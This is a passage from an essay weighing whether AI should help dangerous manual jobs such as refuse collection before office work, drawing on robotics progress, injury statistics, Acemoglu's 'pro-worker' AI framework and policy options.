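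Workers can judge some harms well, such as which bins hurt their wrists and which routes are too long, but deaths are too rare to judge from experience. At the average US rate for 2020 to 2024, a depot with 100 full-time collectors would have one work death about every 31 years, so somebody could work there for 20 years without losing a colleague. National statistics are therefore a better guide to the risk of death, although the crew is still a better guide to pace, strain and boredom.

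Supporters of the proposal can also question how free the workers' judgment is. Most of the men in the London study had left school by 16 with few or no qualifications. Someone in that position who calls refuse collection a good job may mean only that it is better than the alternatives. For many of these men, the alternatives had been factory, warehouse or haulage work.

The critics can answer that people with few choices need more of them, and that engineers should not choose for them. A machine that takes a collector's job leaves the collector with one fewer choice. The Swedish miners could welcome driverless trucks partly because losing a job would not ruin them.

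This answer is convincing about income but less so about danger. The San Francisco collectors owned their company and had good pay and secure jobs, yet Hamilton and colleagues note that their work still carried significant risks. More power might help a crew win safer trucks and shorter routes, but the crew would still have to work in traffic.

Even someone who cares only about preventing injuries has a practical reason to consult workers, because a machine that nobody uses doesn't prevent any. Riek and Irani describe a Japanese nursing home that tried a robot for lifting patients, which might have saved staff from serious back injuries. Within days, the robot was in a closet. Residents found it uncomfortable, and the carers felt that it took away the most important part of their job, caring for people with their own hands.

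The critics face a harder problem in deciding who counts as a worker and how much power each should have. The English waste collectors in Hamilton and colleagues' study included 17 loaders and 10 drivers. If a new truck needed only a driver, the loaders could outvote the drivers and reject it, even if it prevented many injuries. Passers-by would have no vote, although accidents in the waste industry kill some of them too.

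Riek and Irani call for workers to have more control and say over automation, which need not mean a veto. A crew could demand retraining or guaranteed pay before the new trucks arrived. If it could also block the trucks, it would be deciding how much risk pedestrians and future collectors have to bear.

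## Why AI reached office work first, and the view that costs should set the order

AI reached office work before refuse collection mostly for technical and economic reasons. Developers already had huge amounts of text to train on, and they could sell the resulting software cheaply to anyone with a computer. People who think costs should set the order see nothing wrong with this. They argue that developers started where their effort achieved the most, and that the same effort may bring safer machines to manual work sooner.

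### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, since animals have been seeing and moving for so long that these skills feel effortless, while abstract thought is recent and feels hard, even though it may be simpler to reproduce.

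Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave The Robot Report the example of picking up a wine glass. A robot has to locate the glass exactly, move its fingertips there and close them correctly. A computer can win at chess without doing any of this. A split rubbish bag is even harder to pick up, because it changes shape as the robot grips it.

The paradox is a poor guide to the future, though. Narayanan (2026) argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested it. AI researchers pay most attention to tasks on which people and machines differ, such as playing soccer and searching the web. They take little interest in tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving out these tasks makes the pattern look stronger than it is.

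Computer vision was once a standard example of Moravec's paradox. According to *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Vision then improved dramatically within a few years. Robots' physical skills could improve as quickly, but the paradox does not predict when.

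### Data, copies, tests and mistakes

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in large collections of text that people had already written for other reasons. Goldberg estimates in van der Hoeven's *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read that much. Much office work is reading and writing, so the training material resembles the job.

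Robots have no comparable stock of data. A useful record pairs what a robot sensed with how it moved, and the web contains very few such records. Developers have to collect them in purpose-built facilities, as Ben Levin of the data company Scale AI explains in IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*.

Collecting demonstrations to train robots is slow. Lee (2026) reports in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots for an early model. Over 17 months, workers steered the robots through more than 130,000 small jobs, such as opening drawers and picking things up, which is only about 20 demonstrations per robot per day.

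Figure, a US maker of humanoid robots, collects records of human behaviour instead. Its collection, Index, grows by about 35 minutes every second, according to the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology (腾讯科技, in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*). At that rate, Figure would need about 48 years to gather 100,000 years of experience. The comparison is rough because a minute of video contains far more information than a minute of reading, though little of that information is about how hard to grip a towel.

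Simulation is another way round the shortage, since a simulated robot can practise a billion times overnight. But when the skill moves to a real machine, friction may be slightly different or a motor may respond a few milliseconds late, as the blogger adlrocha explains in *Form Before Data*. These small errors can make a humanoid fall over.

Software is also much cheaper to copy than robots. Once a company has trained a language model, serving one more customer takes only computing time, and the customer already has a computer. Every extra robot needs building, delivery and maintenance. Humanoids sold for an average of about $29,600 in the first half of 2026, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). Employers pay about $500,000 just to try out Digit, a humanoid made by the US company Agility Robotics.

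Testing is faster for software too. A program can pass or fail its tests within seconds, and thousands of computers can run such tests at once. A robot practises in real time, and somebody may have to reset the task after each attempt, for example by unfolding a towel. At two minutes per attempt, one robot working around the clock would need almost four years to make a million attempts. Not all office work can be tested as quickly as software. Narayanan points out that nobody can give millions of legal arguments the instant, accurate feedback that a chess program gets.

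Finally, physical mistakes are harder to undo. A person can usually correct a bad draft before sending it, but a robot may break something or hurt someone before anybody can step in. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a robot succeeded in 61.1% of 18 real-world runs and never collided with anything. With its safety layer switched off, it succeeded just as often but collided with something in 27.8% of runs. The sample is tiny, but it shows why safety has to be measured separately from success.

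Even rare failures add up in refuse collection. On a round of 700 bins, a machine that handled 99% correctly would still make seven mistakes.

### General-purpose robots in late 2026

Factories were using about five million industrial robots in 2025, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). Many of them repeat the same programmed movements, whereas developers train general-purpose robot models on many tasks in the hope that the models will adapt to new ones.

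Videos of these robots are weak evidence. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a video may show the only success in 100 attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid what the robot cannot do. Published success rates are better evidence, but they depend heavily on the test. The table shows results for two research models, *TurboVLA* (2026) and *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026), and for Figure's Helix 2.5.

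| Model | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *TurboVLA* | A standard set of simulated tasks | 97.6% |
| *World Dreamer v5-lite* | Four tasks on real robots | 78.8% |
| *World Dreamer v5-lite* | Simulated household tasks in combinations absent from its training | 30.6% |
| Helix 2.5 | Housework in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |

The Helix test is the most informative about how robots perform in unpredictable places. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots had learned these tasks elsewhere but had never seen the rooms or the objects. To pass, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, for example, and an attempt failed if a person stepped in for safety, 腾讯科技 reports. An otherwise identical model that had not learned from Index scored only 9%.

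That improvement is relevant to a dispute among roboticists over whether more training data will solve the problem. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics calls that idea fundamentally flawed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Figure's result suggests that the right data helps a great deal, but a robot that fails 44% of the time is still not ready for routine work.

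Humanoid robots still do little paid work, though the amount is growing. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, Sellers reports. Around 30% of them, or about 7,500, went into real-world work. Most of the others went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. Manufacturers shipped another 16,000 or so in the third quarter, but theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of that growth, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

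The factory and warehouse jobs are narrow. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure's robots positioned more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, roughly one every 50 seconds. Agility's Digit robots have moved more than 100,000 storage boxes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Agility lists three robots there, but neither Agility nor GXO has published how many hours the work took, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

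Agility's total revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, and GXO's chief executive said the company had not yet earned a return on its humanoids. GXO still plans to use more of them and has an agreement with another manufacturer, Apptronik, for up to 1,000 robots over four years, though the rollout depends on successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

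Investors are betting on much more than current sales. Physical Intelligence, which makes models for other companies' robots, had no revenue in October 2026 but was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). Its rival Skild AI said its annual sales rate had passed $100 million. These sums are large for young companies but small compared with the trillions of dollars that, as Narayanan notes, AI leaders want to invest in data centres.

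### The case for letting costs decide

According to the market view, engineers, chips and money that go into one project are not available for another, so the next dollar should go where it would achieve the most. What customers will pay is an imperfect measure of this, but a useful one, because they are spending their own money on their own problems. So far, they have paid far more for office AI than for humanoids. A company that had spent the same money on a refuse-collecting humanoid would probably have a good demonstration video by now, but would not have reduced back injuries among refuse collectors.

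Supporters of this view can argue that office AI makes a society richer and that a richer society can afford safer trucks, so they need not think office work matters more than safety. They can also support a later shift to robots, because as office software gets crowded, each additional dollar achieves less there and investors look elsewhere. This shift may already be happening. Physical Intelligence's new valuation would be nearly double the one from earlier in the year. The Chinese language-model companies DeepSeek and Moonshot are also moving into robotics, according to a Financial Times report listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*.

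In a bolder version of the argument, office AI itself solves the robot problem. Romero mocked an extreme form of it, in which AI becomes smarter than any human and then helps invent a machine that does the laundry.

### Whether office AI speeds up robotics

Language models have already helped robots. In 2023 Google took a model that could process text and images and trained it further on the kitchen demonstrations. According to Lee, the new model, RT-2, received an instruction and a picture from the robot's camera and produced a short string of numbers. These set the position and angle of the robot's gripper and how far it opened. The robot moved a few inches, took another picture and repeated the cycle, sometimes dozens of times for one task.

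In one test, researchers asked the robot to move a can of cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift, which stood near photographs of two other celebrities. It did so, although she had never appeared in the robot data. The model had learned what she looked like from the web and how to move a can from the demonstrations.

Most robot developers now start from a model trained for other purposes. *World Dreamer v5-lite* starts from Qwen3-VL, a model for text and images. In *Praxis-1*, the video-generation company Runway describes reusing its video training to control robots. Delaying office AI could therefore also slow the models that robots depend on, which is a problem for the strong form of the proposal.

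But the link may weaken. Figure built the previous version of Helix on a model for text and images, but trained Helix 2.5 from scratch, first on Index and then on specific chores. If other companies do the same, robots will gain less from advances in language models.

Better office AI could still help by writing control software or designing parts, but it can't do all the physical testing, which requires people to build robot hands, wear them out and build better ones. The human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, according to Newman, and no company has made tiny fingertip sensors that survive heavy use.

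### How long the gap might last

Newman describes a widespread belief in San Francisco's AI industry that AI will soon take over all intellectual work and robots will soon take over all physical work. Intellectual work includes AI research, so if the first prediction came true by 2028, automated researchers could quickly improve the way robots learn, but they would still need robots to test their ideas on.

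Forecasts for humanoid robots point to a gap of at least a few years. Sellers reports that the research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in full production use in factories or supply chains through 2028. Another firm, IDC, expects manufacturers to ship more than 750,000 humanoids a year by 2030. Elon Musk is more optimistic. He expects to start selling Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, to other companies around the end of 2027, beginning with work that includes dangerous and repetitive jobs. He has spoken of building 20,000 a week, or about a million a year.

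Gartner and IDC assume that people will still do most of the research, so automated research could make their forecasts too cautious. Factory capacity is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a small occupation, since IDC's figure for 2030 is about five times the number of refuse collectors in the United States. Reliability, cost and the time it takes to put a new machine to use matter more. Narayanan notes that Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and that factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity.

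If the gap is only a few years, putting office work first does less harm to manual workers. A long gap strengthens the case for the weak form, because many people would be injured while waiting for office AI to help. It strengthens the case for the strong form less, because that would also mean holding back office software for longer.

### Costs that employers do not pay

The market view works only if prices include the main costs, and for injuries they often don't. When a collector suffers a serious back injury, the employer may pay higher insurance premiums and hire a replacement. The collector may lose years of earnings, relatives may provide unpaid care, and public insurance may cover part of the treatment or a disability pension. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an external cost. An employer who ignores these costs will spend too little on safety.

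In a hypothetical case, a bin-lifting machine costs a waste company $60,000 a year more than its current equipment. It saves $35,000 in labour and prevents injuries that would have cost $50,000 in total, of which the company would have paid 40%.

| Yearly amount | Employer | Society, including the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the machine | −$60,000 | −$60,000 |
| Labour saved | +$35,000 | +$35,000 |
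| Injury costs avoided | +$20,000 | +$50,000 |
| Result | −$5,000 | +$25,000 |

The company turns the machine down, although society would gain from it. In general, with C for the machine's cost, L for the labour it saves, H for the harm it prevents and p for the employer's share of that harm, this happens when:

L + pH < C < L + H

In the example, the company would break even if it paid half of the injury costs.

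Saved labour benefits society only if the workers do something useful with the time. If they found no other work, the $35,000 would not count as a benefit to society, and the machine would fail by $10,000 a year. It passes if their new work is worth more than that.

A cheaper safety measure could also change the answer. Suppose a simple lifting aid cost $10,000 a year and prevented 80% of the harm. Society would gain $30,000, more than from the machine, and the company would gain $6,000, so it would have its own reason to buy the aid. Replacing the aid with the machine would then cost an extra $50,000 and add only $45,000 in benefits. The external-cost argument therefore supports safety measures in general, of which robots are only one.

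Defenders of the market can reply that dangerous jobs pay more, so employers already bear some of the cost. An employer who removes the danger may be able to stop paying this extra amount, known as a wage premium for risk. But the premium reflects the full harm only if workers know the risk and can turn the job down, which is hard for many waste collectors. Some work-related diseases also appear so late that the employer may no longer exist.

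A better reply is to make employers pay the full cost of injuries and let them decide whether a robot, a lifting aid or a shorter route is the best answer. The same rule would have to cover harm that the machines do to passers-by. This amendment to the market view is convincing and supports more spending on safety without requiring office AI to wait.

### How much effort could move to robots

Money is the easiest resource to redirect toward physical work. It can buy robots, pay people to record demonstrations and fund long trials. But more funding would not guarantee results, because each use needs its own hardware, data and customers. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence offers other developers a shared model that they can adapt with their own data, which should save some of that effort. Even so, the company has said that construction, surgery and warehouse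 automation "each requires an entire company".

Data centres that train language models could also train robot models. Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power for training its robot model, Helix, according to 腾讯科技. Running a robot model is a different problem because the robot has to react quickly. RT-2 was too large for the robot's own computer, so Google ran it in a data centre and sent commands to the robot over a network.

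Skills transfer less well. People who know how to train large models are useful in both fields, and former Google DeepMind researchers helped found the robotics company Physical Intelligence, but several of its founders were already roboticists. A programmer who builds accounting software would have a lot to learn before designing a durable robot hand or a safe refuse truck.

Of the resources used to develop office AI, data is the hardest to redirect to physical work. A robot can learn from text what a bin is, but not how a full one pulls on an arm when a wheel catches the kerb. For that it needs recordings of the physical work. Halting office AI would free money, chips and some engineers, but it would not produce those recordings. Paying for them directly would do more for refuse collectors and would not require a halt.

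## The view that AI should support workers in every job

Other critics of the proposal think that the order in which AI reaches different jobs matters less than whether it replaces workers or makes them more capable. They would judge a refuse truck and an accounting program by the same standard.

The best-known defender of this view is Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024. In July 2026 he published an essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, in Microsoft AI's new magazine, *The Humanist Review of AI, Issue 01* (2026). Huxiu published a Chinese translation, *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). Acemoglu argues that people learn from a few examples, by trial and error and from one another, while AI models find patterns in huge amounts of data. He thinks combining the two achieves more than making machines imitate people. According to IANS's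 *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026), he partly blames the business models of large technology companies for the focus on automation. Microsoft, one of those companies, paid for the magazine that published his essay.

### Three tools for the same job

In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics. An "automator" gives such detailed instructions that untrained people can do the repairs, so airlines stop paying for training and wages fall. An "assistant" suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic and fills in the paperwork. A training tool prepares mechanics to service spacecraft, which hardly anyone does yet. The assistant also helps novices compete with experienced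 mechanics, so only the training tool makes some workers more valuable without harming others.

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types. On a digging site, the types might look like this:

| Type | Example | Value of workers' skills | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | A screen that shows the operator how deep to dig | Up or down | Lower if fewer people check the depth on foot |
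| Capital-augmenting | A faster excavator | Up or down | Little change |
| Expertise-levelling | Software that keeps a novice's bucket on the planned slope | Up for novices, down for experts | Little change |
| Automating | An excavator that digs by itself | Down | Lower for the operator, uncertain for people nearby |
| Task-creating | A new system that needs specialist technicians | Up | Depends on the new task |

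The definition of "pro-worker" leaves out safety. A collision alarm that saved lives without changing anyone's skills would not qualify, and neither would a driverless excavator, no matter how many injuries it prevented. Anyone who applies this view to dangerous work has to add safety as a separate goal.

The theory also gives the proposal some unexpected support. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that automation does more damage when it makes years of training worthless than when it takes over a task people can learn in a few hours. By that reasoning, a machine that lifts bins destroys less expertise than software that replaces an accountant, although the bin collector still loses a wage.

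### When automation reduces the number of jobs

Automation reduces the labour needed for each unit of output. It can also lower prices, so that customers buy more, and create new tasks for people. For a single industry, the effects combine like this:

Workers needed = N × (1 − s) × (1 + g) + T

N is the original number of workers, s is the share of their work that machines take over, g is the growth in output, and T is the number of workers doing new tasks. A hypothetical earthmoving business starts with 100 workers, and each row of the table adds one effect.

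| What happens | Workers needed |
|---|---|
| Before the machines | 100 |
| Machines do 40% of the work | 60 |
| Lower prices raise output by 10% | 66 |
| Maintenance and remote supervision need 8 workers | 74 |

Without the new tasks, output would have to grow by 67% to bring back all 100 jobs. Refuse collection could hardly grow that much, because households do not throw away much more when collection gets cheaper. Earthmoving could grow more, since cheaper digging may make extra projects worthwhile, but digging is only part of the cost of a building.

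Customers who save money on digging spend some of it elsewhere, which creates jobs in other industries. Acemoglu and colleagues report that these indirect effects have been fairly small in the United States since the Second World War, and that new tasks have done far more to keep people employed. More than six in ten US workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But since 1980 much of the new work has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs. These often require a degree, so a refuse collector who lost work to a machine could not count on getting such a job.

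A tool that only helps workers can also reduce the number of jobs. If it makes everyone 25% faster and output stays the same, a business with 100 workers needs only 80. Tadepalli (2026) argues more generally, in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, that a tool's effect on workers depends on the economy and not on the tool. For example, fertiliser automates none of a farm worker's tasks, but it makes food cheaper, and people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. Cash machines took over part of a bank teller's job, yet they helped teller employment by increasing demand for branches. The iPhone, which nobody designed to replace tellers, later reduced that demand by making mobile banking possible.

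Acemoglu and colleagues accept much of this, since they class tools that make workers faster as ambiguous. The objection is a good reason to distrust the label "pro-worker" on a product, but a weaker reason to ignore how the tool works. If an excavator requires a skilled operator, that operator still has a skill that employers will pay for.

### A forecast that AI progress has partly overtaken

In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would replace no more than 5% of the work people do within ten years. He explains the figure in the July essay. He expected AI to be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks by the end of the 2020s, about 20% of the work in the US economy, and companies to automate about a quarter of that within the decade:

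20% × 25% = 5%

He now concedes that models have advanced much faster than he and many others expected. But he still writes that AI's coding achievements are largely confined to laboratory conditions, and that engineers often spend a lot of time fixing what it produces. This does not match practice at the leading AI companies of 2026, where AI wrote most of the code. The 20% estimate now looks too low, because it assumed that AI would take much longer to master complex office work.

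His estimate of how quickly companies will use AI has held up better. According to the essay, several studies have found little productivity gain at most companies that adopted AI. If AI could automate half of all work, companies would automate 12.5% of all work if they still automated only a quarter of what was possible, or 25% if they automated half. He also expected physical work to take longer, which still looks reasonable given how often general-purpose robots fail in unfamiliar homes.

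Part of the case for supporting workers depends on this forecast. Acemoglu argues that if AI cannot do every task in an occupation, it has to work alongside people who can. As AI becomes able to do more of the tasks, that argument weakens, and keeping people in the job becomes more of a deliberate choice.

People would like to keep some of the tasks AI can do. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 202 US workers rate 171 tasks, most of them done on computers. The workers associated more creativity, happiness and freedom with tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up than with other tasks. This is another reason to let office workers keep particular tasks.

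### Support tools on refuse trucks and digging sites

A collision warning system on a refuse truck uses cameras or radar to detect people nearby and alert the driver, who still decides what to do. It does not have to be nearly perfect to be useful. A system that detects 90 out of 100 people behind the truck can help a driver who also checks the mirrors, but a driverless truck that missed the other ten would be unusable.

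But the alarm helps only if the driver uses it well, and people often use AI advice badly. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool was at least as accurate as nearly two thirds of the radiologists. The tool did not improve their diagnoses, because they often overrode it when it was confident and relied on it when it was uncertain. A truck driver who hears several false alarms on every street may start ignoring the alarm.

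A remote excavator operator works from a cab or office away from the machine, with video screens and the usual controls. The operator keeps the job but avoids rollovers and the daily vibration. Remote operation doesn't protect people on foot near the bucket. If the excavator can also do part of the digging by itself, one operator may be able to look after several machines, and the employer will need fewer operators.

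Machine guidance replaces many of the survey stakes on a digging site. Satellite positioning and sensors on the arm show the operator where the bucket is relative to a digital plan, so fewer people have to walk up to the trench to check its depth. More advanced versions steer the bucket along the planned surface. They help a novice do accurate work but reduce what an experienced operator can charge for it.

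Acemoglu and colleagues give some examples of AI tools already used in manual work. Schneider Electric, a supplier of electrical equipment and services, has a tool that suggests repairs to electricians and engineers, and reportedly halves the time engineers spend writing maintenance reports. There are no data on its effect on wages. Better evidence comes from a food delivery company in China, which in 2024 gave couriers with hearing impairments a chatbot that converts between speech and text. These couriers had received more bad reviews than others with similar experience, partly because the job involves phoning customers. The tool closed that gap, and the couriers then outperformed their hearing colleagues, as their greater experience would suggest.

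Whether a tool supports workers can also depend on how managers use it. An AI assistant for cleaners in the US Pacific Northwest gives advice on stains and checks the finished work by camera. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. A collision camera on a refuse truck could protect the crew or record how long they rest.

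### Tools that learn from the people they help

The main objection to this view is that a tool that helps a worker can also collect the data needed to replace that worker. For example, a remotely operated excavator can record what the operator sees through its cameras and how the operator responds with its controls. Robot developers lack such recordings of physical work.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, the management researchers Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski (2021) called this link the automation-augmentation paradox. They argued that companies cannot keep automation and augmentation separate for long. People who work closely with a machine help improve it until it can do the task alone, and automating one task then changes how people and machines work together on others.

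Acemoglu and colleagues share the worry. "Few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them," they write, and they want laws that give workers ownership of their expertise. The July essay also proposes a market where experts could sell high-quality data. But individual ownership may not protect excavator operators much. One operator's recordings add little to a large collection, so each operator would have a reason to sell cheaply, and the combined recordings could train the machine that replaces them all. Operators would need to negotiate as a group to prevent this.

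Another reply is that in dangerous work, replacing people may be the goal. Warnings and remote controls could prevent injuries now, while the recordings help developers build machines that remove the danger later. The years in between would give employers and workers time to arrange retraining or pensions. This is a fair answer for a waste collector who rides on the back step of a truck, provided somebody pays for the retraining, but a much weaker one for an illustrator, whose work was never dangerous.

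### Policies that could steer development

Acemoglu and colleagues think companies invest too little in tools that support workers. Managers may automate to weaken a union or avoid paying high wages, even if productivity falls, and developers have built their businesses around selling automation. Constantinides and Quercia offer some evidence from 24,758 AI patents, which mostly matched predictable tasks or tasks that people do alone. This evidence is indirect, because a patent may never become a product, and a tool for a predictable task may still leave a person in charge.

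Acemoglu believes that democratic institutions should decide the direction of AI. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans argues that Acemoglu's related idea of confining AI to safe uses would discourage experiments and leave them to a few people. This criticism also applies to the strong form of the proposal, but less to the policies below, which change what developers and employers have reason to build and buy without banning anything.

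Equal taxes on labour and machines would remove one reason to automate. Acemoglu and colleagues write that US tax law puts a much heavier burden on hiring people than on buying software that replaces them. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $55,000. With a 25% tax on labour and 5% on machines, the employer pays $62,500 for the worker or $57,750 for the machine, and chooses the machine even though it costs more before tax. With a 15% tax on both, the worker costs $57,500 and the machine $63,250, so the employer chooses the worker.

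This policy is neutral between manual and office jobs, and it could slow safety improvements. Lower taxes on labour would make a bin-lifting machine less attractive, because a waste company would save less by employing fewer people. A government could avoid that by taxing equipment that prevents injuries at a lower rate.

According to the July essay, businesses assume that technology companies will offer them only automation, and technology companies assume that businesses want only automation. A successful publicly funded demonstration could change both assumptions. Acemoglu and colleagues are helping to develop an AI assistant for teachers, which does not exist yet, and plan to evaluate it first in a large Indian state. Demonstrations would put dangerous work first only if the government chose dangerous jobs for them, but Acemoglu and colleagues recommend starting with health care and education.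 A city that wanted to help refuse collectors could instead fit warning systems to half of its trucks and publish the injury figures for both halves.

Governments can also direct research money through grants or prizes. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024, less than the $3.5 billion that Figure alone has committed to computing power. That is too little to outspend the companies but enough to pay for work they neglect, such as recording refuse collection. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held prize races for driverless vehicles in 2004 and 2005, and Acemoglu and colleagues recommend its competitive model. They warn that most entrants supported this way may fail, which voters may not tolerate.

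Tadepalli objects that nobody awarding a grant or prize can know in advance whether a tool will help workers, since that depends on how the economy responds. The objection is weaker when the goal is safety, because judges don't need to predict wages to count how many pedestrians a warning system fails to detect. This makes it easier to direct research money to dangerous work than to "pro-worker" AI in general.

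Purchasing conditions are the most direct option for refuse collection, because cities either employ the crews or hire the companies that do. A contract could require collision warnings, forbid managers from using the cameras for discipline, and reserve money for retraining. It would also stop a company from winning the work by leaving out safety equipment. Acemoglu and colleagues propose using public purchasing in health care, where government insurance pays for 43% of US spending. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to promote electronic health records, and the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. This is evidence that public money can spread a technology quickly, but not that the technology will make work safer. For earthmoving, cities could set conditions only on public projects.

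Bargaining lets workers negotiate over when machines arrive, who controls the data and what happens to people whose jobs disappear. The Swedish miners who agreed to self-driving trucks did this successfully. Hollywood screenwriters, who had welcomed word processors, went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which threatened the skill that studios paid them for. Bargaining gives the most influence to workers who are well organized, and people in dangerous jobs, including many refuse collectors, often are not. It can also backfire, because managers on bad terms with a union may automate to depend less on its members, as Acemoglu and colleagues note.

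## Refuse collection: what machines have changed

Cities have used labour-saving machines in refuse collection for decades, most of them without AI, so there is some record of how the machines have affected safety. Several cities report that injuries fell sharply after they introduced the machines, but they often also changed their routes, employed fewer collectors or handled injury claims differently at around the same time.

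### What injures refuse workers

The most common cause of death among refuse workers involves their own truck, according to NIOSH, although passing motorists also hit workers on foot.

Many more workers survive their injuries. NIOSH estimates that refuse trucks were the main source of 26,300 injuries that needed emergency hospital treatment from 2012 to 2022, give or take 9,300. Transport incidents made up 44% of these injuries, and in about a quarter of those incidents, or roughly 3,000, a worker fell or jumped from a truck on the road.

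The estimate leaves out injuries that had little to do with the truck, such as cuts from broken glass in a bag. One collector in Newfoundland needed eight stitches after such a cut, Jordan reports for the Canadian Union of Public Employees in *In-house solid waste boosts safety for CUPE 3034 crew*. The head of the local union branch said that needle injuries and hurt backs, arms and knees were "happening regularly". *Prevalence and Determinants of Occupational Injuries among Solid Waste Collectors* gives a rough breakdown for one company in Ghana, where 78 of 358 collectors reported an injury in the previous six months. Falls caused about 40% of the injuries and sharp objects 24%. The shares may be quite different in richer countries, where the equipment and the waste are different.

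The latest US injury rates in the table come from *Collection worker injuries down, but landfill injuries up in 2025* (Quinn, 2026). The earlier figures come from Waste Dive and the trade magazine Waste Today.

| Cases per 100 full-time workers | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste collection | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Landfills | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Sorting plants | 3.6 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

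All three rates for 2025 are about twice the private-industry average of 2.3. They probably understate the risk to people who handle waste, because they also cover office staff.

The injury rate for waste collection fell by 28% between 2019 and 2025. Side loaders may explain some of that, but the rates do not separate companies by type of truck, and the number of cases across private industry also fell, by 14% over the same years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Single years are even less informative because the rates fluctuate. The collection rate fell to 4.3 in 2023 before rising to 5.0, and the landfill rate rose by more than half in 2025.

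### From the back step to the cab

The rear loader, which has an opening at the back, is the oldest type of truck still in common use. It has a crew of a driver and one or two collectors. The collectors ride on the steps and throw in the bags by hand, which exposes them to every hazard described above.

A rear loader with a tipper spares collectors most of the lifting. The collector wheels a cart to the back of the truck, where a hydraulic lifter empties it. The waste industry calls this semi-automated collection. It protects collectors' backs and shoulders, but they still walk in the road.

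With an automated side loader, the driver works a mechanical arm from the cab, so nobody has to lift anything, touch the waste, cross the road or ride on the truck's step. *Automated Applications for Infrastructure Owner-Operator Fleets* (National Academies, 2024) describes these trucks as common in the United States. Mount Airy, North Carolina, paid $760,000 for one in 2021, and officials expected to offset the cost by cutting collectors' positions as people left or moved to other work.

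Side loaders cannot do every job. The City of Riverside, California, says crews of three there still use rear loaders for bulky items and on some routes that the automated trucks cannot get through.

Cameras and sensors can help the driver aim the arm. In a more automated version, software finds the bin in the camera image, works out its distance and angle, and guides the gripper to it. This saves the driver hundreds of small hand movements a day. It adds little protection from traffic or heavy lifting, because the driver of an ordinary side loader is already in the cab. The software could prevent serious injuries if it also stopped the arm whenever somebody stepped in front of it.

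Collision warnings, which can go on any of these trucks, address the most deadly hazard. Some systems also brake automatically when the truck is reversing.

Driverless refuse trucks have not got beyond trials. Volvo tested one in Sweden that drove itself from bin to bin along a route mapped in advance. The truck measured distances with lidar, a sensor that uses laser light, and stopped if an obstacle appeared. A worker on foot still handled the bins and no longer had to climb in and out of the cab, but was still in the street beside a moving vehicle. As of 2024, the National Academies found no such truck on sale and noted no evaluation of a US trial.

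### What cities report

In 2023 Syracuse, New York, gave residents wheeled carts and fitted its trucks with tippers. Shoulder injuries in the sanitation department then fell from 17 a year to one, a city analyst said in Pukatch (2024), *After 'remarkable success' in trash cart rollout, Syracuse preps to rollout recycling*. By 2025 there were none, and the cost of shoulder claims had fallen from $147,000 in 2022 to zero, according to the City of Syracuse's *City Sees Improvements in Employee Safety Through Various Initiatives* (2026).

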